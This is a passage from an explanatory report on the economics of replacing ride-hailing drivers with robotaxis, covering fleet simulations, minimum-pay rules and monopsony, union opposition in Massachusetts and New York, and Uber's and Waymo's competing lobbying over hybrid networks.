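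| Assumption changed | Requests served with no AVs | Requests served with 8,000 AVs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 68.7% |
| Passengers value an AV ride at $60 more | 90.2% | 66.2% |
| Passengers value an AV ride at $60 less | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| AVs cost $10 to run | 90.2% | 73.7% |
| AVs cost $60 to run | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Drivers keep 60% of the fare | 81.2% | 71.0% |
| Drivers keep 50% of the fare | 46.6% | 64.9% |

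Service improves only under fairly extreme assumptions. Passengers would have to strongly dislike autonomous vehicles, the vehicles would have to be very expensive to run, or drivers would have to keep only half the fare. Uber's drivers keep about 70% on average, which is within the range where service gets worse.

I think the simulation is good evidence that a platform could lose drivers faster than it adds robots, but weaker evidence that this would persuade the platform to keep its drivers. Excluding the cost of buying the cars, the platform's profit rose with every self-driving car it added, even as more customers went without a ride. It lost fares but made more on the remaining trips. A real platform might care more about losing customers, because they could switch to a competitor. The simulation leaves this out by treating Uber, Lyft and Via as one company.

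In Gao's one-neighbourhood model, a platform would replace all its drivers if an AV's capital cost per hour were below a threshold. When fares are equal and AVs cost nothing to run, that threshold is what drivers could earn elsewhere. At $33 an hour, it is $792 a day for a car that is available around the clock, several times the fixed costs estimated earlier for any robotaxi. By this test, platforms keep drivers today mainly because they can't get enough robotaxis.

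The test understates the case for keeping human drivers because demand in the model never varies. Even the New York simulation mainly covers trips between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays, with a separate run for the morning rush. Neither run has one fleet serve a whole day, so the simulation leaves out the strongest reason for a platform to keep people, which is the cost of robots that sit idle at night.

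### Holding robots back to keep drivers

A platform that needs people at peak times may have to give them trips that a robot could have taken more cheaply. *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, by Freund and colleagues, compares four ways to organise the business: an open platform supplied by both an AV supplier and human contractors, a service that the AV supplier runs without people, a platform that leases AVs, and a single company that owns the whole operation. In every arrangement that includes people, AVs risk getting too little work because the contractors need enough work to stay.

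Suppose the 200 peak drivers in the invented city would quit unless they got five hours of work a day instead of three. The platform could give them two extra hours that robots would otherwise work. Since a driver costs $20 an hour more than a robot, this would cost $8,000 a day, while replacing the drivers with robots would cost an extra $20,000 a day. The platform would do better to give the drivers the extra hours, and people's share of the work would rise from 15% to 25%. Keeping the drivers would remain cheaper until they demanded eight hours a day, the same threshold as before.

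Drivers can therefore do better on a platform that depends on them than on one that always sends the robot first. Their gain comes at the expense of whoever owns the robots. An outside supplier that expects its cars to stand idle while people get the trips will provide fewer cars. *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms* finds that this can make an open platform far less efficient than a single company that owns everything. The paper proposes a usage commitment, in which the platform guarantees the supplier a certain amount of work. With this guarantee, the open platform does better than either leasing or a service without people.

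This matters for Uber because most of its robotaxis belong to partners. A guarantee would make the partners more willing to supply cars, but Uber would have less freedom to give drivers extra trips in quiet hours. Drivers' work would then rise and fall more with demand. Drivers could learn more about their prospects from the contracts than from Uber's promises to keep a hybrid network.

Castro and Frazelle's *Getting Out of Your Own Way* (2024) studies a platform that owns its AVs and also recruits drivers. The platform chooses the size of its fleet and the drivers' wage, and drivers decide whether to join by comparing what they expect to earn with their other options. Li and Zardini explain that the model assumes AVs always get trips first.

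One result is that a higher wage can lead to fewer drivers. The higher wage makes AVs more attractive to the platform, which buys more of them. Drivers then spend less of their time with passengers and can earn less overall. Suppose drivers earn $30 for each hour with a passenger and are busy 60% of the time, or $18 an hour overall. If the rate rises to $33 but extra AVs cut their busy time to 50%, they earn $16.50 an hour overall.

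Castro and Frazelle also found that a platform can lose money by keeping the option to buy more AVs after it has seen how many drivers join. This is probably because drivers foresee that the platform will be tempted to buy more, so fewer of them sign up. A platform that wanted to keep drivers might do better to commit in advance to a limited number of AVs, though Uber has published no such limit.

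Models differ on whether AVs must harm drivers. Gao cites work by Benjaafar and colleagues in which they don't necessarily do so, depending on how the platform sends out its cars. In Gao's own model, the platform may even favour human drivers when they keep a small enough share of the fare, because it earns so much from their trips that it wants to keep them. That would be poor protection, since drivers would keep their trips by accepting low pay. Castro and Frazelle assume that AVs will eventually become cheap enough to eliminate human drivers entirely.

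### What passengers gain from a shared app

Passengers may gain more than drivers from a network that combines AVs and human drivers. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, model a fixed fleet of AVs alongside a flexible pool of drivers when demand is uncertain. An app with more cars can usually find one closer to the customer, so splitting the market between two apps makes both less efficient. If one company controls all the AVs and runs them on its own app, and drivers are quick to leave when work is scarce, fares can end up higher than before the AVs arrived. Only an app shared by AVs and drivers lowers fares in every version of the model, and fares are lower still when several AV companies compete.

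Early figures are consistent with some advantage from having robots and human drivers share a platform. Uber says waits in Austin and Atlanta are 25% shorter than on robotaxi-only platforms, according to Axios. But Truslow and Higgins report that in February 2026, Waymo passengers in Austin waited about 30% longer than passengers with Uber's human drivers, and their trips took 45% longer. Human drivers were still providing faster service, which gives Uber a reason to keep them that is unrelated to their pay.

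Lian and van Ryzin's model shows why passengers benefit when human drivers and AVs share an app, and Uber can use it to argue for laws that require hybrid networks. But the model doesn't guarantee that many people will still be driving on the app once AVs get cheaper, so Truslow and Higgins go a little too far when they conclude from its results that a hybrid network could be the ideal long-term arrangement.

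### Storms, blackouts, small towns and passengers who need help

Uber has other reasons for a mixed network besides peak demand. It argues in its policy paper that human drivers keep the service running when AVs have to shut down without warning, for instance in bad weather or a blackout. Truslow and Higgins list blackouts in San Francisco among the recent problems city officials have had to work through with AV operators. They also note that demand for rides spikes in bad weather, so a storm could stop AVs just when the platform needs the most cars.

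Like DoorDash's couriers, drivers are a convenient backup only if enough of them are still driving. In the invented city, losing all 200 robots at the peak would leave 200 drivers to do the work of 400 cars. If the platform had already replaced its peak drivers, it would have no service. Higher fares might bring back some former drivers for a day, but they would need a suitable car, valid insurance and an active account. A platform that wants a reliable backup therefore has to give people some work in ordinary weeks. As the robots get better at dealing with snow and power cuts, the value of that backup will fall.

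The case for keeping human drivers is stronger in small towns. City Observatory's *Autonomous vehicles*, a commentary on the economics of AV fleets, calls places with few potential passengers "thinner" markets, where each vehicle earns less per hour and customers wait longer. A robot with only four hours of work a day falls well short of the 8-hour threshold. The operator also has to map the area and set up support before the first trip, and a small town has fewer trips to spread that cost over. For these reasons, Uber's estimate that 8,000 American cities won't be workable for AVs in the foreseeable future is plausible, though cheaper cars and software that needs less mapping would shrink the number.

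Human drivers could also extend a robotaxi service beyond its mapped area. *Planning and operation of ride-hailing networks* models a platform that chooses where in a city to run AVs and uses drivers for passengers who start or finish outside that area. The platform can then serve the whole city even if its downtown robotaxis can't drive to distant suburbs.

But a hybrid network can still leave the outskirts underserved. Uber warns that AVs left to market forces will concentrate in wealthy city centres, citing San Francisco, where robotaxis spread through rich neighbourhoods but were absent from nearby Oakland. In the New York simulation, the outer neighbourhoods lost the most service even though the platform used both people and AVs. Uber could avoid that by paying drivers more for trips in outlying areas or sending some robotaxis there, but either would cost it money.

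Some passengers will need a person's help no matter how cheap robots become. Uber mentions older people, passengers with folding wheelchairs and people with limited use of their hands or arms. Even an autonomous vehicle with a ramp can be useless to someone who can't fold a wheelchair or fasten a seat belt alone. Other passengers may want help with luggage or prefer to travel with a driver.

Uber doesn't publish how many trips involve such help, so the amount of work this would provide is hard to estimate. The platform could also employ attendants at hospitals and stations, or send someone along in the AV when a passenger asks. An attendant who rides along would cost about as much as a driver, so on those trips the platform might as well keep the driver. It may not offer the service at all, because helping someone into a car takes time and Uber's fares depend mainly on distance and how long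 the ride takes. Uber says accessible service will require "deliberate policy choices", which suggests that it doesn't expect the market alone to keep drivers for the people who need them most.

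## Do better pay and stronger rights for gig workers speed up automation?

Some cities and states protect drivers and couriers by setting minimum pay or letting them form unions. If this makes human work more expensive, companies have more reason to automate it. Uber warns in its policy paper that autonomous vehicle operators may favour cities with high labour costs because "replacing human drivers yields greater economic returns in those places". Uber has an interest in making this argument, since pay rules raise its costs.

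### Dearer drivers, more machines

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when labour becomes more expensive relative to other inputs, people look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, higher pay can also speed up automation without any new invention, because firms switch a task to an existing machine once the machine costs less than a person.

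A city's pay rule probably affects where companies send self-driving cars more than it affects the technology's development. Companies develop the software for many cities at once, so one city's rule barely changes the reward for inventing it. While robotaxis are scarce, higher driver pay in one city may just draw them away from another.

In Massachusetts, the incentive to automate could be large. *Massachusetts Is on Track to Destroy Rideshare* (Curtis, 2026), a critical article on a conservative news site, gives the state's pay floor for ride-hailing drivers as $32.50 an hour. The floor covers the drive to the passenger and the trip itself, but not the wait between jobs. A trip that takes half an hour in all would pay at least $16.25 on average, compared with $12.25 in the earlier Bay Area example. A robotaxi with the same costs as in that example would need 8 trips a day instead of 12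 to match the driver.

Higher driver pay makes robotaxis more profitable where they are as busy as Waymo's, but it may not determine whether they are cheaper than drivers there. It is more likely to do so in smaller cities, where a robotaxi might make only ten trips a day.

Cheap and flexible gig work should delay automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a related effect from Acemoglu and Restrepo's work: people who lose their jobs to machines compete for the remaining jobs, which lowers wages and makes further automation less worthwhile. Suppose a driver costs $30 an hour and a robot $25. If displaced drivers push pay down to $26, the saving from each further robot falls from $5 an hour to $1. With a pay floor of $28, it would fall only to $3. The floor therefore weakens this check on automation, which works only by lowering drivers' pay.

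Uber's warning is mainly about places that tie drivers' protections and benefits directly to fares. If a city adds $1 to each human-driven ride to pay for drivers' insurance but adds nothing to robotaxi rides, it gives robotaxis a $1 price advantage. The city could remove that advantage without cutting drivers' benefits by adding the $1 to robotaxi rides too.

### Why a platform might automate even when pay is low

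Monopsony power is a buyer's ability to hold down what it pays, in this case what a platform pays workers. A platform has this power if a pay cut would drive away only some of its drivers. It also has a reason to limit recruitment, because attracting more drivers means raising pay for all of them.

Suppose 100 drivers will work for an app at $20 an hour, and the app has to raise the rate for everyone by 10 cents to attract each additional driver. Hiring the 101st driver at $20.10 means also paying the other 100 drivers 10 cents more, which adds $30.10 an hour to the app's costs in total. A robot at $25 an hour would add less, even though it costs more than any driver earns.

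If the app needs 120 cars on the road, its cheapest choices are:

| Pay floor | Drivers' hourly pay | Drivers | Robots | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17.50 | 75 | 45 | $2,437.50 |
| $20 | $20.00 | 100 | 20 | $2,500 |
| $22 | $22.00 | 120 | 0 | $2,640 |
| $26 | No drivers hired | 0 | 120 | $3,000 |

Without a pay floor, the app hires only 75 drivers because the 76th would add $25.10 to its costs. With a floor of $22, it has to pay every driver $22 anyway, so the 76th adds only $22 and the app hires people instead of robots. Once the floor rises above $25, robots do all the work.

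A pay floor can therefore slow automation or speed it up, depending on where the government sets it. In this example, any floor between $17.50 and $25 increases the number of drivers. If robots cost $18 an hour instead, that range would be $14 to $18. The range would keep narrowing as robots got cheaper, and a floor that once protected drivers could lead companies to replace them with robots.

Azar, Chugunova and colleagues developed the theory behind this example in *Monopsony and Automation* (2023), and compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2015. One more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced employment by about 2% on average. The effect was about 60% stronger in areas at the 75th percentile for employer concentration than in areas at the 25th. They had no data on how many robots each area installed, so they estimated its exposure from its mix of industries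 and the spread of robots in Europe. The results fit the theory, but don't show that employers bought robots because they had power over pay.

The theory may also fit gig platforms less well than factories. It assumes that a firm pays all its workers the same rate, but DoorDash can raise its offer for a single order until someone accepts. If an app could pay only the 101st driver more, that driver would add just $20.10 to its costs, and the extra reason to automate would disappear. When drivers use several apps, each app also has less power to hold down pay.

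### Evidence from factories and ride apps

The most detailed evidence that higher minimum pay leads to more robots comes from manufacturing. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, found that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. This effect is modest. If 10 in every 1,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, the increase would raise that number to about 10.8.

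*Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the study followed roughly 240,000 American manufacturers from 1992 to 2021, using customs records to see when they began importing robots. The study also compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where business conditions are similar but the minimum wage differs. In that comparison, the increase was 8.4%. The study did not measure what happened to the workers, and factories that install robots sometimes expand and hire more people.

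The economists Grace Lordan and David Neumark looked at a wider range of jobs in an earlier study, *People Versus Machines*. They found that when states had higher minimum wages, low-skilled workers were less likely to hold jobs that machines could do, according to Newsday's *Will higher wages lead more people to be replaced by robots*. Workers in those jobs were also more likely to become unemployed, though they may just have been changing jobs more often.

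MfgRobots' *Higher Minimum Wage Spurs Robotics Investment, Study Finds* overstates the study's findings in its title. Lordan and Neumark used the Current Population Survey from 1980 to 2015, which collected data on people's work but not on robots. They also defined automatable jobs mainly as routine ones. Driving through traffic isn't routine in that sense, so their findings probably have little relevance to Uber's drivers.

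In February 2024, the ride-hailing platform Lyft guaranteed drivers at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) used data on about 47 million rides to compare Los Angeles, where the policy started early, with two neighbouring markets where it started three months later. Drivers' weekly hours on Lyft rose by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the method, and they also earned more per hour. Lyft's earnings did not fall.

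This fits the example in which a floor brings in more drivers. But Lyft offered the guarantee voluntarily, and it is for a share of fares, not a minimum hourly wage, so Lyft still pays nothing while drivers wait. Some of the extra hours may have come from drivers who would otherwise have worked for Uber.

Platforms can also respond to higher pay without buying machines, as Uber and Lyft did in New York City. In 2019 the city required ride-hailing platforms to pay drivers at least $17.22 an hour after expenses. The rule raised drivers' incomes and attracted more drivers, so each made fewer trips. Uber and Lyft then raised fares and locked some drivers out of their apps at certain times, according to *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025).

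Ghasemi and colleagues tested such lockouts in a simulation of Amsterdam with two competing platforms, 200 potential drivers and 2,000 travellers. With no pay floor, drivers earned about €12.50 an hour. With a floor 20% above the €12 an hour they could earn elsewhere, average earnings rose to €14.20 an hour and more people drove. When the platforms could lock drivers out, those still working earned even more, but fewer people could work and passengers got worse service. A lockout cuts the cost of idle drivers immediately and needs no new vehicles, so a platform facing a higher pay floor might try it before robotaxis.

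New York's pay rule for restaurant couriers counts the time they spend waiting for orders, while Seattle's sets minimum rates per minute and per mile for jobs that couriers accept. A robot in New York would therefore save a platform the cost of a courier's waiting time as well as the cost of the delivery. DoorDash nevertheless introduced its robot Dot in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have neither kind of rule but suit the robot better than New York does.

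None of these studies measures whether gig platforms adopted more robots or AVs after pay rose. The factory results make such an effect plausible, but any estimate of its size on gig platforms would be a guess.

### Have robotaxis gone first to high-pay cities?

If Uber is right about the incentive, robotaxis should have appeared early in places with strong pay rules. The record is mixed.

| Place | Pay floor for ride-hailing drivers | Driverless rides for the public | Other likely reasons |
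|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | None | Yes | Permissive state law, dry weather, wide roads |
| Austin and Houston | None | Yes | Permissive state law, little snow |
| San Francisco and Los Angeles | 120% of the local minimum wage | Yes | State permits, mild weather, high demand |
| New York City | $17.22 an hour after expenses in 2019 | No | State law, crowded streets, snow |
| Boston | $32.50 an hour | No | No state law permitting the service, snow, old streets |

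California fits Uber's warning, but Arizona and Texas don't, and the two cities without driverless rides have some of the country's strongest pay rules. Legal pay floors are an imperfect measure of what drivers earn, because drivers in a city without one may still earn well, and the floors differ in whether they count waiting time or expenses. Even so, the table suggests that labour costs have not been the main reason for where robotaxis operate.

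Boston is a hard place for robotaxis even apart from its labour laws. Waymo's *Back to Boston* (2026) mentions the city's cobblestones, narrow alleys and roundabouts, and says the company is still testing its system in some of the country's snowiest cities. Density probably helps robotaxis in New York and Boston, but crowded streets also make driving harder.

The incentive Uber describes could still be real. Places that protect drivers' pay often have strong unions too, which can keep robotaxis out of the markets where they would save the most money. Companies are willing to spend money to enter New York. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*), but that apparently includes $12.7 million from an Uber-backed group that campaigned for changes to insurance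 law, so they spent much less on robotaxis.

### How drivers kept robotaxis out of Massachusetts

Massachusetts drivers gained higher pay and a union before robotaxis arrived. In 2020 Maura Healey, then the state's attorney general, sued Uber and Lyft, arguing that their drivers were employees. Her successor reached a settlement that gave drivers minimum pay and benefits, according to MASSterList's *Healey scores union points, hails App Drivers Union*. In November 2024 voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise while remaining independent contractors.

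Massachusetts certified the App Drivers Union as the representative of its ride-hailing drivers on 22 May 2026. It was the first ride-hailing drivers' union in the United States and covered nearly 70,000 people, according to the governor's office (*Governor Healey, Labor Leaders Celebrate Establishment of First Rideshare Drivers’ Union*, 2026). When Governor Healey celebrated with the union four days later, someone in the crowd held a sign that read "Waymo Keep Out".

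That spring, Healey's administration had considered using an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act, to allow driverless ride services. Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary and an early investor in Uber, discussed the idea with labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union. They objected, and the administration dropped the provision, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises Boston Globe reporting.

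The App Drivers Union had allies. The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025) reported that unions had rallied against a driverless-car bill the year before. Darlene Lombos, head of the Greater Boston Labor Council, said then that AVs would displace about 70,000 app drivers and tens of thousands of truck, transport and delivery drivers. Those numbers are based on nearly everyone losing their work, but they help explain why other unions supported the drivers. Healey was also running for re-election in 2026, and Mark Fagan, a Harvard transport expert whom Wilkins quotes, called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc".

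Many voters had their own doubts about safety. In a March 2026 poll of 500 Massachusetts voters, three quarters opposed allowing driverless vehicles in the state, according to MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo*. A coalition that included the App Drivers Union paid for the poll. Waymo replied that more than 40,000 Massachusetts voters had signed a petition supporting driverless vehicles, and that people who can try the technology tend to change their minds.

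The unions were better at stopping a new law than at getting one passed. A Massachusetts House bill to require a human back-up driver in every driverless car also stalled in March. Waymo couldn't offer driverless rides until the state acted, so the unions could win by preventing that. In Texas, where driverless cars are already legal, unions would have to persuade lawmakers to restrict them.

Their victory in Massachusetts may not last either. Paley told the Globe that the administration would keep talking to labour and business leaders. If cheaper robotaxis become common in neighbouring states, passengers may press Massachusetts harder to allow them.

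In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also withdrew a plan to expand driverless services. WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026) reports fierce opposition from transit workers, taxi drivers and ride-hailing drivers. Streetsblog Empire State reports that even the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, opposed the plan.

### Letting robotaxis in on workers' terms

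Lawmakers could also allow robotaxis and strengthen drivers' rights in the same law. A Washington, DC, bill that councilmember Charles Allen revised in November 2026 would let ride-hailing drivers organise and bargain collectively. It would give the same rights to contractors who repair autonomous vehicles or their charging equipment (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). The bill would also limit each operator to 200 vehicles.

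That cap would protect some human work directly, no matter how much drivers earned. It would also make each robotaxi more expensive to run, because the $2 million depot in the earlier example would cost about $27 a day per car.

*Buckner on Giannoulias’ self-driving car concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that a representative of the Service Employees International Union proposed allowing one driverless car onto the road in Illinois for each driver who leaves Uber or Lyft. Nobody would have to lose a job to make room for a car, but the same representative said each driverless car replaces four drivers, which matches Uber's estimate for California. If 1,000 drivers quit, the rule would therefore admit enough cars to do the work of 4,000. Unless the market was growing, protecting the remaining drivers' work would require admitting only one car for every four drivers who leave.

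## Which firms gain from full automation, and why does Uber lobby to keep human drivers?

Uber has been an unlikely ally of unions in slowing the spread of robotaxis. In 2026, while committing billions of dollars to autonomous vehicles, it pressed lawmakers in New Jersey and Washington, DC, to require companies that offer driverless rides to provide human-driven ones as well. Waymo, whose robotaxis Uber's customers can book in Austin and Atlanta, opposed the idea. Each company was lobbying for rules that favor what it already has. Uber has an app and millions of drivers but no self-driving software of its own, while Waymo has the software, the cars and an app but no drivers.

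### What each firm owns

A company that has only run driverless cars has no drivers to replace, so every passenger it wins from a human-driven app is new revenue. Waymo is the largest such company in the United States. Electrek put its fleet at more than 3,500 vehicles in 11 metropolitan areas in July 2026, and The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules* reports more than 500,000 rides a week. In February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana forecast that Waymo would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

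Tesla also owns its software and app, and it builds the cars. Electrek counted only a handful of Teslas driving without supervision in July 2026, while Asianet Newsable reported that many of Tesla's robotaxi rides in Austin, Dallas and Houston had no safety driver. Both reports could be true if the service is very small. Amazon's Zoox designed a vehicle without a steering wheel and began giving free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025. It was still waiting for a federal decision on that design in July 2026, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

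Baidu, an internet company, is the Chinese firm most like Waymo. Its Apollo Go service runs robotaxis in Wuhan, Beijing and other cities, and Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. It has also agreed to supply cars to Uber and Lyft outside China. Didi, China's largest ride-hailing platform, has millions of drivers and is also developing its own self-driving cars, as Uber did until 2020. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery platform, builds drones and small delivery vehicles, much as DoorDash does. Its drones had made about 450,000 deliveries by the end of 2024, as many orders as the whole platform handled in under five minutes on its busiest day in July 2025.

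| Firm | Has its own driving technology | Uses human drivers or couriers | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | No, but owns shares in developers | Yes | 4.1 billion trips and deliveries, third quarter of 2026 |
| Lyft | No | Yes | About 830 million rides in 2024 |
| Waymo | Yes | No | Over 500,000 rides a week, July 2026 |
| Tesla | Yes | Only as safety monitors | A handful of unsupervised cars, July 2026 |
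| Zoox | Yes | No | Free rides in Las Vegas from September 2025 |
| Baidu | Yes | No | 250,000 rides a week, October 2025 |
| Didi | Yes, in development | Yes | About 16 billion trips in 2024 |
| Meituan | Yes, for deliveries | Yes | Over 150 million orders on its busiest day in July 2025 |

*Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives a combined total of 28 billion trips for Uber, Lyft and Didi. Subtracting Uber's and Lyft's trips leaves the figure for Didi.

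Didi has the most direct financial reason to replace its own drivers, because it could keep the whole saving from each driver it replaces if its self-driving cars work well. Uber and Lyft would have to share the saving with whoever supplies the robotaxi, and they could lose the ride if the supplier takes bookings through its own app.

### Who keeps the saving

A single driver has almost no power to bargain with Uber for more money, because if one of its 10.2 million drivers and couriers leaves, another takes the trip. A robotaxi company has more, because it can withdraw hundreds of cars at once and, if it has its own app, keep carrying passengers without Uber.

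A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The least that a robotaxi company with its own app should accept from Uber for a trip is:

M = c + (k / K) × (f − c − a)

Here f is the fare, c is the cost of running the car for one trip, and a is the cost per trip of running an app, including payments, customer support and marketing. The car makes k trips a day on its owner's app and K trips a day on Uber's. Before fixed costs, the owner earns k × (f − c − a) a day on its own app and K × (M − c) a day on Uber's, where M is the payment per trip from Uber that makes the two equal.

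In the earlier Bay Area example, the fare was $17.47, the driver got $12.25 and a robotaxi cost $4.73 a trip to run. Suppose the robotaxi makes 18 trips a day on its owner's app and 30% more on Uber's, which is the advantage Uber reports for Austin and Atlanta. If running its own app costs the owner $3 a trip, then M, the least it would accept from Uber per trip, is $12.22, three cents less than Uber pays a driver. If the owner could keep its cars just as busy without Uber, it would want $14.47, and Uber would make more by sending a driver.

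Uber can bargain much more easily with a supplier that has no app of its own. Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, has completed more than 100,000 rides through Uber in Dallas (Koetsier, 2026, *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of*). At the costs in the example, $8.45 a trip could cover such a company's car and its operation, though depots and software would raise that figure. Uber could then save up to $3.80 a trip. The more suppliers of this kind Uber has, the closer it can push the price to their costs.

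Passengers may also get part of the saving, because platforms that get cheap robotaxis at the same time may cut fares to compete. Siddiq and Taylor's *Ride-Hailing Platforms: Competition and Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) models competing platforms and finds that access to autonomous vehicles (AVs) can reduce their profits when AVs are expensive and owned by the platforms, or cheap and owned by individuals. Platforms can therefore all rush to automate without becoming more profitable, since none wants to be the only one without robotaxis.

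### How Waymo began to leave Uber

Uber and Waymo settled their lawsuit over trade secrets in 2018, and in 2023 they put Waymo's cars on Uber's app in Phoenix. That arrangement ended in May 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* that passengers noticed the cars were gone before the companies confirmed it. Phoenix was the only city where people could book a Waymo through either app, so Waymo could compare the two. Waymo then moved the cars into its own Phoenix fleet, where they also carry DoorDash orders. Uber said it was preparing to add another robotaxi partner there.

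In July, Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal* reports that Waymo's cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the current contract ends. Passengers in those cities will therefore be able to use either app for at least four months. Uber pointed out that it could bring in other suppliers once Waymo's exclusivity ends. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber's shares still fell by more than 4% on the day of the news.

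The fall is striking because the partnership is small. Waymo had 300 cars in Austin in April, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), while Uber arranges about 300 million trips and deliveries a week. Investors were presumably worried about what Waymo would do elsewhere. TTNews reports that after starting in Atlanta in June 2025, Waymo announced no new cities with Uber and opened its own app in six more cities.

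The companies had also quarrelled over the service. Waymo was unhappy with how Uber routed and cleaned its cars, while Uber complained of restrictions on how it could deploy them, the Financial Times reported, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026). Some people blamed Uber's routing when a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta in May. Uber had written to Waymo about cars illegally passing school buses.

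Mawakana's main complaint in November was about the hybrid network itself. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) reports that she called booking a Waymo through Uber a "crapshoot" because passengers can't be sure of getting one. Better cleaning or routing wouldn't fix this, because Uber gains from being able to send whichever car is closest or cheapest. Waymo wants customers who ask for a Waymo, and it can't easily build a following on an app that may send them a car with a human driver.

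Uber is in a stronger position than the loss of one supplier suggests. Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh modelled competition between ride-hailing platforms and companies that own robotaxis. Maryland Smith's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), a summary from Tunca and Xu's university, says the platform often does better unless robotaxis are far cheaper. To offer more rides, a platform can attract drivers by taking a smaller commission, while a robotaxi company has to buy more cars.

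A platform also loses less in a price war than a robotaxi company does. Suppose competition pushes the fare for a $20 ride down to $16, and Uber still keeps 30%. Uber gets $1.20 less and the driver gets $2.80 less. A robotaxi company loses the full $4, because the cost of the car doesn't fall with the fare. Uber is protected in this example mostly because its drivers accept lower pay, and some of them would eventually quit.

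The study therefore gives Uber a reason to keep its drivers, at least while Waymo is trying to take its customers. But the advantage depends on not owning cars, and if Uber has to finance many of the robotaxis it has ordered, it will take on the same fixed costs as Waymo. The researchers also found that both kinds of company can earn much less when they compete, and that passengers may wait longer because low fares attract many more riders. Waymo would have to accept losses for some time, which Alphabet can afford.

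### The rules Uber proposed

Uber's proposal, which it calls a hybrid-network requirement, would require any app that offers robotaxi rides to offer rides with human drivers too. The robotaxis themselves would still have no driver. Waymo could comply by putting its cars on an app like Uber's or by recruiting its own drivers. Some headlines were misleading, including one from The Rideshare Guy that said Uber was lobbying to put human drivers in Waymos, although the article itself explained the proposal correctly. A rule that put a person in every robotaxi, like the one in the failed Massachusetts bill, would remove most of the saving from automation. Uber's rule would preserve that saving but affect who gets it.

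The New Jersey version was the most specific. An Uber lobbyist circulated draft language that would require people to drive 85% of the rides for three years on any platform offering driverless service, according to documents obtained by Wired's Aarian Marshall. eWeek reports that the wording was not in the pending bill in July and had not become law.

An operator under that rule would need 85 human-driven rides for every 15 driverless ones. If Waymo started with 200 robotaxis making 18 trips each a day, it would also have to provide 20,400 human-driven trips a day. At 15 trips per driver, that would take 1,360 drivers a day, and Waymo has never had any. Uber would have to change almost nothing, because robotaxis make well under 0.5% of its trips worldwide and their share could grow more than thirtyfold before it reached 15%.

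In Washington, DC, Uber was mainly fighting a bill that Councilmember Charles Allen introduced in May 2026 to allow robotaxis without a safety operator. Robotaxi companies would have paid 15 cents a mile, half for public transport and half for education and training for drivers at risk of losing work. The charge would have been $18 a day for a car that drives 120 miles. The robotaxi in the earlier cost example saved only $48 a day compared with human drivers, before the costs of interest, depots and software, so the charge would have taken a large part of the saving.

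Javi Correoso, who leads Uber's US policy team, told a council roundtable that the law should guarantee people the choice of "an Uber that's driven by a human". Correoso also argued that a market with only robotaxis would give Waymo a monopoly, and that robotaxis can't physically help older or disabled passengers, according to Ride AI, a transport newsletter. Waymo replied that it did not oppose hybrid networks, but did oppose a law requiring any one model. It said it was ready to invest tens of millions of dollars in the city and hire hundreds of people.

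Waymo has another good argument against the requirement, reported by Sellers (2026) in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*. It competes with Uber's human drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so passengers who want a driver can open Uber's app. This argument is convincing as long as enough drivers keep working. If robotaxis took so many trips that drivers quit, as in the New York simulation described earlier, passengers could lose that choice even without a ban on human drivers. However, a rule about what an app must offer wouldn't make drivers stay either, unless it came with better pay or a minimum share of rides.

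Allen's revised bill of November was much more cautious. Rogers, a think-tank analyst who opposes Uber's proposal, lists changes that include a lower charge of 7.5 cents a mile and a citywide limit of 800 robotaxis, in addition to the limit of 200 per operator. The list does not include the hybrid requirement. Bash (2026) reports in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* that the council's transport committee voted the bill down on 12 November. Uber did not get its rule, but Waymo still couldn't offer driverless rides in Washington.

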